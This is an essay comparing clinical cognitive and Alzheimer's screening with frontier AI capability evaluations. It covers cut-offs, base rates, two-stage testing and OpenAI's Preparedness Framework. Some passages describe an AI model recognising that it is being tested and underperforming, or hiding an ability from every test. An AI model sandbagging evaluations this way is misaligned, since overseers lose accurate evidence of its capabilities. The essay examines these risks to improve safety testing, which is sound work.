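The MoCA is harder overall, but it has some easy questions. *The Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA): updated norms and psychometric insights* reports that several items were "scarcely sensitive" in 579 healthy people in Northern Italy, especially naming the place and tapping on hearing a particular letter. A review, *Investigating the factor structure of the Montreal Cognitive Assessment*, lists a study of 74 cancer patients with MCI for whom naming the city, place and year was too easy.

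In *Accuracy of the Short-Form Montreal Cognitive Assessment Chinese Versions*, a computer chose which MoCA items to give each of 6,981 people, based on how much the next item would add. Everyone got clock drawing and digit repetition, but only 6% got animal naming, which is worth three of the test's 30 points.

Together, these studies provide less evidence about mild impairment than a screen for MCI would need. Only 43 of the people in McGrory's four studies had an MCI diagnosis, and only one study checked that its test measured a single ability, as the model assumes. But the studies consistently found that delayed recall is among the hardest items.

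### Short forms that lose little

If many questions give the doctor so little information, leaving them out should do little harm. Valles-Salgado and colleagues compared the 15-minute Addenbrooke's Cognitive Examination (ACE-III) with its five-minute version, the Mini-Addenbrooke. A full neuropsychological assessment had found MCI in 56 of the 140 patients. The AUC was 0.861 for the long version and 0.867 for the short one, a difference well within what chance could produce.

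Valles-Salgado and colleagues think the short version does well because it keeps only the tasks most sensitive to early MCI, such as giving the date, learning and recalling words, and drawing a clock. The tasks it drops, such as naming objects, tend to become difficult later. Calderón, Beyle and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric properties of Addenbrooke’s Cognitive Examination III (ACE-III)*, also found that different parts of the ACE-III are sensitive to different levels of impairment. Brevity itself is no advantage, since the Memory Impairment Screen also takes five minutes and its AUC in the Madrid patients was only 0.672.

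The comparison somewhat favors the Mini-Addenbrooke because the researchers scored it from the patients' answers to the full ACE-III instead of giving it separately. People wait longer before recalling the words in the full test, which makes recall harder and may have helped to reveal mild impairment.

Shortening a test can also go wrong. *The Optimal Short Version of Montreal Cognitive Assessment* (Liew, 2019) compared seven short versions of the MoCA in 4,606 people at US Alzheimer's centres. Only two matched the full test, and only one of those, by Roalf and colleagues, also matched it among people with more education. That version takes less than five minutes and detected 87% of people with MCI or dementia, with a specificity of 72%, compared with 84% and 76% for the full MoCA. Many of the other short versions had ceiling effects among educated people. A short form seems to work if it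 keeps enough of the hard questions, which can be checked by trying it on patients who have always done well on tests.

Even a long battery may detect little before symptoms appear. Hassenstab, Nicosia and colleagues (2021), in *Is comprehensiveness critical?*, followed 6,230 older adults who were cognitively normal when they took both the MoCA and a much longer set of tests. Of these, 608 later developed symptoms. The AUC for predicting who would develop them was 0.64 for the MoCA and 0.66 for the longer tests, only modestly better than guessing. The average MoCA score was about 26 out of 30, so a ceiling can't fully explain the weak prediction. Many of these people may not have begun to decline when they were tested.

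### Where early gains in AI hide

People who develop dementia usually start near the top of the scale, so their scores can stay at the ceiling through the early stages. A dangerous AI capability starts near the bottom. On a task hard enough to represent the danger, a model close to succeeding may score zero, just like one that is nowhere near it. Easier tests may not separate the two models either, because today's models already get nearly every question right, so an evaluator can be left with no test of intermediate difficulty.

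A score of zero also doesn't prove that a model can't do a task. A model with a true success rate of 14% has about a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row, so 20 straight failures are compatible with any true rate up to about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, an evaluator needs 29 runs if the true rate is 10%, and 299 if it is 1%.

A model's 1% success rate can matter if failed attempts have no consequences and successes are easy to recognise. Someone who lets the model try a hundred times has a 63% chance of at least one success. The same rate is much less useful to someone who gets only one attempt or would be caught after a failure.

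Multiple-choice tests are particularly bad at showing early gains. A model that guesses at random scores about 25% on four-option questions. If it can reliably answer 2% of them and guesses the rest, its expected score rises to only 26.5%, which is hard to distinguish from luck.

AI agents scored near the floor on the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis. The projects had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Trained evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects, or about six. A true rate anywhere from about 1% to 6% could have produced that result, so the pass rate could hardly distinguish one agent from another.

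Thirteen months later, scores on the index were well above the floor. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3% of projects, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If all the projects were equally hard, each would provide about ten times as much information at a pass rate of 41% as at 2.5%. The test became good at comparing leading models only after they could do a large share of the work, which is too late for early warning.

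### Getting a signal from failures

One remedy is to give partial credit. Mazeika and colleagues also showed evaluators the work of two agents on the same project and asked which was closer to completing it. They turned these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. Two agents that both fail nearly every project can still have clearly different ratings. In 2025 the ratings showed that newer agents were steadily improving, while the pass rates had barely moved.

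Partial credit can mislead if the parts are easier than the whole. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that an agent could satisfy the items and still produce work below a professional standard. Counting the steps a model completes in a simulated cyberattack carries the same risk, since the last step may be much harder than the others. Partial credit is more useful as a reason to look more closely than as a measure of how near the model is to succeeding.

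For tests with set answers, evaluators can sometimes use the probability that the model gives to the correct one. A model that raises this probability from 2% to 20% may still choose a wrong answer, so its score can stay the same even though it has improved. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) presents an item-response model that combines such probabilities with ordinary right-or-wrong records. Evaluators can't use these probabilities for a long project, because it has no single correct answer.

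Evaluators can also run each task many times and count a model as successful if any attempt works. With 100 attempts, a model that succeeds 1% of the time gets at least one success 63% of the time, and a model that succeeds 3% of the time does so 95% of the time. A single attempt would make the two models almost impossible to tell apart. But repeated runs of one task only show how the model does on that task, so evaluators still need a variety of tasks.

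*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a statistical rule for checking results as they come in and ending the evaluation once they are clear enough, so that evaluators don't have to run everything hundreds of times. An evaluator looking for rare successes would have to set a strict standard for "clear enough", because 20 failures in a row would be conclusive for many other purposes.

The most direct remedy from item response theory is to include tasks at many levels of difficulty. If tasks are spaced two logits apart, any model within their range is at most one logit from the nearest task, which then provides at least 0.197 of a possible 0.25 units of information. As a model improves, it should start to pass the easier tasks before it can do the dangerous one. This works only if the easier tasks require the same ability as the dangerous one. A model might become excellent at answering biology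 exam questions and still be unable to help anyone in a laboratory.

### Stretching the ceiling

Repeated runs also help at the ceiling, if the evaluator scores them the opposite way. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that people find easy, in families of four closely related versions. One asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. On a single try, the best five of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% correctly, so they were all at the ceiling. When a family counted as solved only if a model was consistently right across repeated tries and versions, the same five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, which widened the spread from two percentage points to twelve.

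Most of this follows from multiplying probabilities. If its errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time has an 89% chance of being right four times in a row. The stricter score therefore mainly magnifies small differences in error rates, rather than revealing a hidden weakness. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

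Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if five models, given four tries each, got it wrong at least once, so the error rates aren't typical of easy questions in general. A question that every model answers correctly 97% of the time has a 46% chance of at least one wrong answer in those 20 tries. Some questions must have been kept because of unlucky errors, and models will tend to do better on those next time without having improved.

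The strict score suits a developer who wants to know whether a model is dependable enough for routine work. For dangerous capabilities, it is usually more useful to score whether the model can succeed at all, and by that measure the five leading models solved every family. An evaluator who waited for consistent success before raising an alarm would miss the first signs of a new ability.

### Shorter AI benchmarks

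AI evaluators also want short forms, because running a large benchmark on every new model is slow and expensive. Early methods looked for a small, fixed set of questions to represent the whole benchmark. *Anchor Points* (2023) used the answers of existing models to find such a set. A few questions were usually enough to predict how a new model would answer the rest, though the predictions were worse for unusual models. In 2024, Maia Polo and colleagues released tinyBenchmarks, which cuts several well-known benchmarks to about 100 questions each. In 2025, Kipnis and colleagues released metabench, for which they analysed the results of more than 5,000 models on six benchmarks.

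A fixed set of questions has the same weakness as a short clinical test, since questions that suit an average model will be too easy for a strong one. Adaptive tests choose each question based on the answers so far. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes one such method, which reports an estimate of ability instead of a percentage score. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe another, ATLAS, in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*. They estimated the difficulty, discrimination and guessing rate of every question from the answers of more than 3,000 models. ATLAS starts with a question of average difficulty and updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer. It then picks at random from the five questions that would be most informative at that level, and stops when the estimate is precise enough.

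HellaSwag has 5,600 questions about how a short passage is likely to continue, and ATLAS needed only 41 of them on average. Its ability estimates differed from those of the full benchmark by 0.157, on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3. The average error was 0.240 for a random sample of 100 questions and 0.198 for tinyBenchmarks. One of metabench's two fixed sets had an error of 1.570, much worse than choosing questions at random.

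On HellaSwag, though, the estimates are less precise than ATLAS's computed standard error indicates. Li and colleagues set ATLAS to stop when the standard error fell to 0.1, which should mean an average error of about 0.08. The actual error was twice that. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, it was 0.064, no higher than expected. An evaluator who relies on the computed standard error could be too confident that a new model is no stronger than the last.

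### When the new model is stronger

All of these methods estimate question difficulty from existing models' results. A developer watching for dangerous capabilities wants to test a model that may be better than any of those, and the estimates might not hold for it.

Li and colleagues checked this by estimating question difficulties from 2,998 models released before May 2024 and testing 322 later ones on ARC, a set of science questions. Under the strictest stopping rule, the average error in ability rose by half, from 0.084 to 0.126. That error is tolerable for ranking models. But later models are not necessarily stronger, and many on the public leaderboard that supplied the data were far from the frontier even then.

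*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods of predicting a model's full benchmark score from a subset of the questions, using 19 benchmarks. When the new models resembled earlier ones, the simple approach of taking a random sample of questions and predicting the rest by regression was hard to beat. When the new models were stronger than any the methods had learned from, accuracy fell sharply, and few methods did better than averaging the scores on a random sample. Zhang and colleagues conclude that benchmark prediction fails "just when it is most needed". Their own method consistently beat the random-sample average, but the gains were generally modest and still depended on the new model being similar to earlier ones.

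*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes a smaller experiment that used 14 models from OpenAI, Meta and Google to choose a fixed set of questions, then used that set to rank three models from other developers on nine measures. The fixed set ranked the three perfectly on five measures but in roughly reverse order on two, and nothing in its results indicated which rankings were wrong. An adaptive test beat random sampling on seven of the nine. With only three models, one swapped pair changes the result a lot, so the exact figures mean little.

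Other recent work has similar limits. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026), question sets chosen with older Llama and Qwen models carried over only somewhat to newer ones, and the study had no data on the best Qwen models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and warns that its difficulty estimates may not apply to larger frontier models.

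The way researchers clean their data can make the problem worse. Before estimating difficulties, Li and colleagues removed questions on which the models hardly differed, including any that no model could answer. They also removed questions that had little correlation with a model's total score. Suppose three models out of 3,600 solve a question, and all three are among the strongest, about 2.5 standard deviations above average. The correlation is only 0.07, below the limit of 0.1, so the question is removed. These rules are sensible for ranking existing models, because such questions add almost nothing to the ranking, but they make early gains harder to detect, because a new ability would first show on questions that no model has yet solved. A developer who shortens a benchmark for safety testing should put those questions back by hand, after checking that they have correct answers.

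*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) offers a way to extend the scale when a new model falls outside it. The method searches for questions at the edge of what the new model can do. The new model's answers alone can't show whether it is strong or the questions are easy, so nine older models whose abilities have already been estimated answer the same questions. With 50 new questions, that adds 450 combinations of model and question, which is practical for short questions but perhaps not for tasks that take days.

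The panel is least useful when the new model is far ahead. If all nine older models fail a question, their answers show that it is too hard for them, but not by how much. *Knowing When to Stop* points out that many safety tests may not even have a bank of questions with known difficulties. Their designers have to judge in advance how hard each task is, perhaps from how long it takes a human expert, and then find out whether they were right when the first model passes.

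## Setting the cut-off and deciding who takes the long battery

However well the questions are chosen, someone has to decide which scores call for the long battery. Moving the cut-off to miss fewer cases also produces more false alarms, and moving it the other way does the reverse. The size of each change depends on where the cut-off already is. Moving it doesn't make the test any better at distinguishing cases from non-cases.

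### Moving the cut-off on the MoCA

*Accuracy of the Montreal Cognitive Assessment Tool for Detecting Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Islam and Hashem, 2023) pooled 13 studies and calculated the MoCA's accuracy at twelve cut-offs. The table applies five of those cut-offs to 1,000 people, 200 of whom have MCI.

| Scores that count as impaired | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found (of 200) | False alarms (of 800) |
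|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or below | 40.0% | 96.3% | 80 | 30 |
| 22 or below | 73.5% | 91.3% | 147 | 70 |
| 23 or below | 79.5% | 83.7% | 159 | 130 |
| 25 or below (usual) | 93.7% | 58.8% | 187 | 330 |
| 27 or below | 99.0% | 17.5% | 198 | 660 |

Raising the cut-off from 22 to 25 finds 40 more people with MCI and adds 260 false alarms, or about 6.5 false alarms per extra case. Raising it again to 27 adds about 31 false alarms per extra case.

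These pooled figures are rough because the studies behind them had a high or unclear risk of bias. Specificity also drops from 99.4% to 98.6% when the cut-off falls from 19 to 18. Lowering the cut-off cannot reduce specificity within a single group of people, so the rows probably draw on different studies.

*The Montreal Cognitive Assessment and the mini-mental state examination as screening instruments* (2011) reports much the same trade-off in a single group of 135 people, 46 of whom had MCI or dementia according to separate neuropsychological testing. A cut-off of 26 had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 52%, so it caught all but one of the impaired people but also flagged about 43 of the 89 healthy ones.

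Its conclusion recommends 26 for primary care and a lower cut-off for memory clinics. Thomann, Berres and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced diagnostic accuracy for neurocognitive disorders*, argue that a family doctor deciding on a referral should keep false positives down, which points to a lower cut-off in primary care too. The two papers agree fairly well about how the test performs, but disagree about whether a missed case or a false positive is worse.

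Researchers don't always mean the same thing by "a cut-off of 26". Thomann and colleagues describe the original rule as counting 25 or below as impaired, while Malek-Ahmadi and Nikkhahmanesh write it as 26 or below. In the pooled figures, counting a score of 26 as impaired lowers specificity from 58.8% to 36.5%. AI developers could make the same mistake with an indicative threshold unless they write down whether a score exactly on the threshold counts as reaching it.

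### The arithmetic of two stages

Suppose that only people who test positive on the short battery take the long one, and that a person counts as a case only after testing positive on both. If the two tests make their errors independently, then

combined sensitivity = Se₁ × Se₂

combined specificity = 1 − (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)

where Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity of each test. The second stage lowers sensitivity, because it can lose cases but can't add any. It raises specificity, because a healthy person now has to fail twice.

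Among 1,000 people with a base rate of 7%, a short battery with 76% sensitivity and 83% specificity, the pooled figures for the Mini-Cog and dementia, would find 53 of the 70 cases and raise 158 false alarms. A long battery with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, given to everyone flagged, would then confirm about 48 of the cases and clear all but 16 of the false alarms.

| Base rate | Scheme | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Long batteries given |
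|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Short only | 53 | 17 | 158 | 0 |
| 7% | Short, then long for positives | 48 | 22 | 16 | 211 |
| 7% | Long for everyone | 63 | 7 | 93 | 1,000 |
| 50% | Short only | 380 | 120 | 85 | 0 |
| 50% | Short, then long for positives | 342 | 158 | 9 | 465 |
| 50% | Long for everyone | 450 | 50 | 50 | 1,000 |

At a 7% base rate, the two-stage scheme needs about a fifth as many long batteries as testing everyone. About one quarter of positives are correct after the short battery, and three quarters are correct after the long one. But 17 of the 22 missed cases never reached the long battery. Even a perfect second stage would find only 53 cases, so a developer who wants to miss fewer than 17 has to improve the short battery or set its cut-off to flag more cases.

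### When the two tests make the same mistakes

It is optimistic to assume that the two tests' errors are independent, because a person with poor hearing or little schooling may do badly on both without being ill. If the false alarms overlap as much as the two specificities allow, 93 remain after the second stage, compared with 16 under independence.

Shared errors have a different effect on real cases. The people the short battery finds will tend to be the obvious cases, whom the long battery will also find, so more than 48 of the 53 may test positive on both. The people it misses will tend to be hard for the long battery to find as well. Giving the long battery to the 17 missed people would find about 15 of them if the two batteries' errors were independent, but only 10 if the errors overlapped as much as possible.

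An AI model can deliberately cause both batteries to make the same error. A model that recognises a test and underperforms could pass both for the same reason, and the second pass would add little evidence. Kaur (2026) makes this point formally in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If all of a model's answers follow from one strategy that it adopts when it infers it is being tested, more tests can't reveal more than that strategy allows.

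### When the base rate is high

At a base rate of 50%, the same short battery misses 120 of 500 cases and correctly clears 415 of the other 500 people. A negative result is therefore right only 78% of the time, compared with 98% at a base rate of 7%.

A new frontier model is usually closer to the 50% case than to a community screen, which looks for a few cases among many healthy people. A developer preparing a major release expects the new model to beat its predecessor, which may already have come close to the capability threshold, as several models may have done in 2025. A reassuring score on a short battery is then weak evidence that the new model is below the threshold.

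One objection is that nobody knows the base rate for any particular capability threshold. Doctors can count how many people in a town have dementia, but a developer crosses a given threshold only once and has no large population of similar models to count. Kaur similarly calls the rates at which models produce chemical, biological or nuclear harms "contested and largely unmeasured". The 50% is a judgement about one model, and it could be far too high for a distant threshold.

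A developer can still check how much the answer depends on that judgement. With the same short battery, a negative result is right 99.7% of the time at a base rate of 1%, 93% at 20%, and 46% at 80%. If reasonable estimates of the base rate range from 20% to 80%, a negative result isn't enough to rule out the capability.

A better test doesn't remove the problem. In *Cut‐points and gray zones*, Hazan, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider a blood test for Alzheimer's with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. If a doctor thinks before the test that the patient has an 80% chance of having the disease, a negative result is right only 69% of the time. Hazan and colleagues think such a test is most useful when the doctor puts the chance at around 50%, because either result then changes that estimate substantially.

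The base rate also depends on what the developer is testing. During training, a developer might test a new version of the model every week, and each version has only a small chance of being the first to cross the threshold. A short battery suits this weekly testing much better than it suits a final decision about release.

### Two cut-offs instead of one

A single cut-off treats someone who barely passes the same as someone who gets full marks. Thomann and colleagues suggest two cut-offs on the MoCA. A score of 23 or below counts as impaired and a score above 26 as normal. Anyone scoring 24 to 26 would have a fuller assessment or take the MoCA again in six to twelve months.

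The lower cut-off wrongly classified 12% of healthy volunteers as impaired, and the upper one wrongly classified 9% of patients with mild impairment as normal. No single cut-off did nearly as well on both. For example, when scores of 24 or below counted as impaired, the test missed 26% of the mildly impaired patients and flagged 26% of the clinic patients whose cognition was normal.

Doctors have gone further with this design in blood tests for Alzheimer's. The most promising tests measure p-tau217, a form of the tau protein whose level in the blood rises when amyloid has built up in the brain. The alternatives are an expensive PET scan for amyloid or an invasive lumbar puncture to collect spinal fluid. A blood test that spared most patients both would be valuable even if it left some cases undecided.

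Brum, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *A two-step workflow based on plasma p-tau217*, tested their workflow on 348 people with MCI. They combined the blood test result with age and a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's to estimate each person's chance of having amyloid. They classed people with a low estimate as amyloid-negative and those with a high estimate as positive, and assigned only the middle group to a lumbar puncture. PET scans were the reference standard.

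| Sensitivity and specificity used to set the cut-offs | Cleared (wrongly) | Sent on | Accepted as positive (wrongly) | Correct after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 122 (22) | 47 | 179 (14) | 88.2% |
| 95% | 100 (11) | 101 | 147 (7) | 90.5% |
| 97.5% | 76 (5) | 143 | 129 (3) | 92.0% |

Stricter cut-offs reduced the number of people wrongly cleared from 22 to 5 but tripled the size of the middle group. Overall accuracy rose by only four percentage points because the spinal fluid test also gave wrong results, about 5 under the loosest cut-offs and about 20 under the strictest.

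Brum and colleagues set the cut-offs on the same 348 people whose results they reported, which makes the scheme look somewhat better than it is. They also applied the middle pair of cut-offs to 84 patients in Canada, using a different version of the blood test. The scheme was still right 89% of the time and would have avoided 57 of the 84 lumbar punctures.

The size of the middle group varies widely. With cut-offs set at 95%, it was 16% of cognitively impaired patients in *Highly accurate blood test for Alzheimer’s disease* and 27% in *Performance of Plasma Phosphorylated tau-217*. At 97.5%, it grew to about 61% in the second study, and it was 43% of 185 patients at seven Catalan memory clinics in *Predictive Ability of Plasma p‐tau217 for β‐Amyloid Status*. If a test leaves more than half of its results undecided, it does little to reduce the number of people who need the next test.

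The design seems to work less well for the earliest cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Plasma p-tau217 for Detecting Pathological Cerebrospinal Fluid Changes* covers people with no cognitive impairment. Even with the lenient 90% cut-offs, 56% of them fell in the middle group, compared with 13.5% of Brum's MCI patients. Of the 53 people in the high group, 15 had no sign of amyloid in their spinal fluid. The two studies differ in other ways, but the scores of people with and without the disease probably overlap more when it is early. Evaluators looking for early gains in AI should expect a large middle group for the same reason.

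Hazan and colleagues also have practical doubts. Clinics may not have enough scanners or staff for everyone with an intermediate blood test result, so those patients could wait a long time, and the second test may also be borderline. A doctor could instead monitor these patients and repeat the blood test, although nobody yet knows how long to leave between tests.

In AI, the developer would apply the required safeguards as soon as a model scored high on the short battery, without first proving that the model is dangerous. A low score would clear the model until the next test, and only a middle score would send it to the long battery. If the evaluators had no time for the long battery, the developer could treat a middle score as positive too. This is easier to accept than it would be in medicine, because a developer can relax safeguards later, whereas a wrong diagnosis may already have led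 to treatment.

### Different standards for triage and confirmation

The *Alzheimer's Association Clinical Practice Guideline on the use of blood-based biomarkers* (2025) sets different accuracy standards for blood tests depending on their use. A triage test, which helps decide who needs more testing, should have a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 75%. A test that replaces a PET scan or lumbar puncture needs at least 90% for both. The guideline applies only to patients with measurable impairment in specialist care, and warns that many commercial tests do not meet these standards, especially with a single cut-off.

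A triage test can have lower specificity because a later test can correct a false alarm, but it still needs high sensitivity because nothing later corrects a miss. The Alzheimer's Association's *Clinical Practice Guideline* summary states that a negative triage result rules out Alzheimer's pathology. That claim is too strong for a test that only just meets the triage standard, because 12% of its negative results will be wrong if half the patients have the pathology. The panel reviewed 49 studies of 31 tests, but the Association calls its recommendations conditional and the certainty of the evidence low (Palmqvist, Whitson and colleagues, 2025, *Clinical practice guideline for blood‐based biomarkers in the diagnostic workup*).

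How many false alarms are acceptable also depends on how easily people can get the second test. *Cutting through the noise* describes standards from another group, the Global CEO Initiative on Alzheimer's Disease. The group asks for a specificity above 85% in primary care but accepts 75% to 85% in specialist care, where confirmatory tests are easier to get. Likewise, an AI company with a team ready to run the long battery can accept more false alarms from the short one than a company that has to book outside experts months ahead.

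### Letting the costs choose the cut-off

A common way to choose a cut-off is to maximise Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This implies a judgement about how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm, and that judgement changes with the base rate. Among 1,000 people with a base rate of 20%, one percentage point of sensitivity is two people with the condition, and one percentage point of specificity is eight people without it. The index weights these points equally, so it treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 50%, it treats them as equally bad, which few people would accept for a dangerous AI capability.

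It is better to state openly how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Call this ratio L. At a base rate of 20%, raising the MoCA cut-off from 22 to 25 adds about 6.5 false alarms for each extra case it catches, so the change is worthwhile if L is above 6.5. At a base rate of 50%, it adds only 1.6, so a higher base rate justifies a higher cut-off even if L stays the same.

In a two-stage scheme, a false alarm from the short battery usually leads only to an unnecessary long battery, while one from the long battery can delay a release or restrict a useful model. L is therefore much larger at the first stage, so the first cut-off should be the more cautious of the two.

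Kaur uses the same reasoning to work out how much evidence a developer needs before releasing a model. Write the chance that the model is dangerous as odds, so that 50% is 1 to 1. A clean test result multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a clean result from a dangerous model divided by the chance of one from a safe model. Releasing the model is the cheaper choice only if the odds have fallen to 1/L or lower, so the likelihood ratio has to be no higher than

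1 / (L × prior odds)

In the example, a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.29 (0.24 / 0.83) on the short battery and 0.11 (0.10 / 0.90) on the long one. The table shows how much worse a miss can be than a false alarm before each result is no longer enough to clear the model.

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Highest L at a 50% base rate | Highest L at a 7% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short battery negative | 0.29 | 3.5 | 46 |
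| Long battery negative | 0.11 | 9 | 120 |
| Both negative, independent errors | 0.032 | 31 | 410 |

Kaur considers a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If that regulator started from even odds that the model was safe, they could not clear it even after it had passed both batteries. Passing a second long battery would be enough, but only if its errors were independent of the first's. Kaur takes independence to mean starting again with different people or a new random seed, and carrying nothing over. A hundred prompts count as one trial if an expert adapts each prompt to the previous answer.

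Simple question sets need to be very large to meet the same standard. Suppose the regulator wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers 1% or 0.5% of the time. With L at 100 and even odds, 915 prompts without a harmful answer would be enough. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, the number rises to 92,097. Both figures assume independent prompts. If the prompts come in families of ten variations with a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, they provide about as much information as half as many independent prompts.

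All of this depends on knowing how often a battery detects a capability that a model has. Measuring that requires a positive control, which is a model known to have the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them. Without that figure, AI evaluation has no equivalent of the 76% and 90% in these examples.

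People also disagree about L. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that some stakeholders would rather tolerate unnecessary audits, while others would rather tolerate dangerous systems escaping scrutiny. A developer may need to move the cut-off as models improve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer as saying it may adjust its "alert thresholds" if faster progress makes its safety buffer too small.

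### When to skip the short battery

A short battery isn't worth running as a gate if the developer would run the long one regardless of the score. In the example with a 50% base rate, no negative result from the short battery is enough to clear the model if L is above 3.5. For a serious capability threshold, L is surely higher than that, so the developer should go straight to the long battery.

The earlier comparison of schemes shows the harm in not doing so. At a base rate of 7%, using the short battery as a gate avoids 789 long batteries but misses 15 cases that they would have found, or about 52 avoided per missed case. At 50%, it avoids 535 and misses 108, or about five per missed case. Gating also produces fewer false alarms. Even so, a company should prefer the gate at 50% only if it considers missing a dangerous capability little worse than running five more long evaluations.

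If the base rate is very high, the long battery may also not be worth waiting for. If a developer is already 95% sure (odds of 19 to 1) that a model has crossed the threshold, passing both batteries would only lower that probability to about 38%. It makes more sense to apply the safeguards and use the long battery to find out what the model can do.

### Detecting a threshold as capabilities rise

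The calculations so far treat an evaluation as a single event. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model a programme of tests run while AI keeps improving. They place the tests on a danger scale from 0 to 10. An AI model always fails tests above its true level, and tests at or below that level have some chance of revealing what it can do. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level any test has revealed, so it can be below the true level but never above it.

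Let r be the rate of detection per unit of danger. If r is constant, the chance that evaluators still haven't noticed a crossing when the model is d units past the threshold is

e^(−rd)

In the main example, the threshold is at level 5. With a high detection rate, evaluators notice the crossing after an average of 0.5 units of further progress. At a quarter of that rate, they take 1.5 units on average, and the probability that they still haven't noticed by level 10 is just under 0.1. A rate of 0.5 fits that probability, since e^(−0.5 × 5) is 0.08.

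Bova and colleagues then let the testing rate fall to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if evaluators ran out of money for harder tests. The weaker programme's chance of missing the crossing rises to 0.4, while the stronger programme's is only about 0.1, because it usually detects the crossing at a level between 5 and 6. If the threshold is above level 6, both programmes miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

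If evaluators spend their whole budget on tests above the threshold, they can't see the model approaching it and may have no safeguards ready when it arrives. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the budget between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers. This gives developers a reason to start building the hard, long batteries before the short ones show any need for them.

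The numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has measured r for a real set of tests. The model also treats the results of new and old tests as independent, so it would overestimate the chance of detecting an ability that an AI system hides from all the tests. And it assumes that tests never give false positives, so in the model adding a test can never do harm and there is no cut-off to choose. Bova and colleagues warn that, in practice, staff facing a tight deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false positive, and that will be easier to do if most of the earlier warnings really were false.

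## How AI developers combine short and long evaluations

A company's promises about how it will respond to an early warning partly determine whether its staff can dismiss one. Developers make these promises in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists several features the frameworks share, such as a testing schedule and an intention not to underestimate what a model can do. The frameworks differ in how much they let developers conclude from a reassuring result on the short battery.

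### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) resembles a clinic's two stages. It sets separate High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice make a known weapon. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or if it can complete the whole process of making one without a human. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a model that reaches High, and also during development for one that reaches Critical.

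The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers AI agents that go well beyond existing ones, even if only staff will use them, and major changes such as letting customers fine-tune a model. It covers smaller updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain.

Before releasing a covered model, OpenAI runs what it calls scalable evaluations, which are automated tests of abilities that stand in for the dangerous one. OpenAI sets an indicative threshold for each test in advance, although the framework doesn't include the actual scores. To see what a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers use its most powerful settings, the best available supporting software, and a version that almost never refuses. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to use the model.

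The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI. The group has three options. It can decide that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards. If no score reached its indicative threshold, it can decide that the model is below the capability threshold and recommend nothing further. Or it can ask for a "deep dive", the long battery, which may include attacks by human experts, consultations, and studies in which people do real laboratory work.

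These options resemble the two cut-offs that doctors use for Alzheimer's blood tests, where only the middle group goes on to a second test. But at OpenAI, a committee decides which group the model belongs to, and it can choose whether to order a deep dive whatever the score. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the committee's recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

OpenAI also uses deep dives to check that its automated tests measure the right things. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company says it needed automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases, and that experts continue to do the deep dives. The framework calls for these checks periodically but sets no timetable.

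### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It keeps the two stages but is clearer about what the short battery can show. Some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score on them doesn't establish that it has. OpenAI evidently expects false alarms from these tests and uses them mainly to clear models, as a doctor would use a triage test. The company also says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out.

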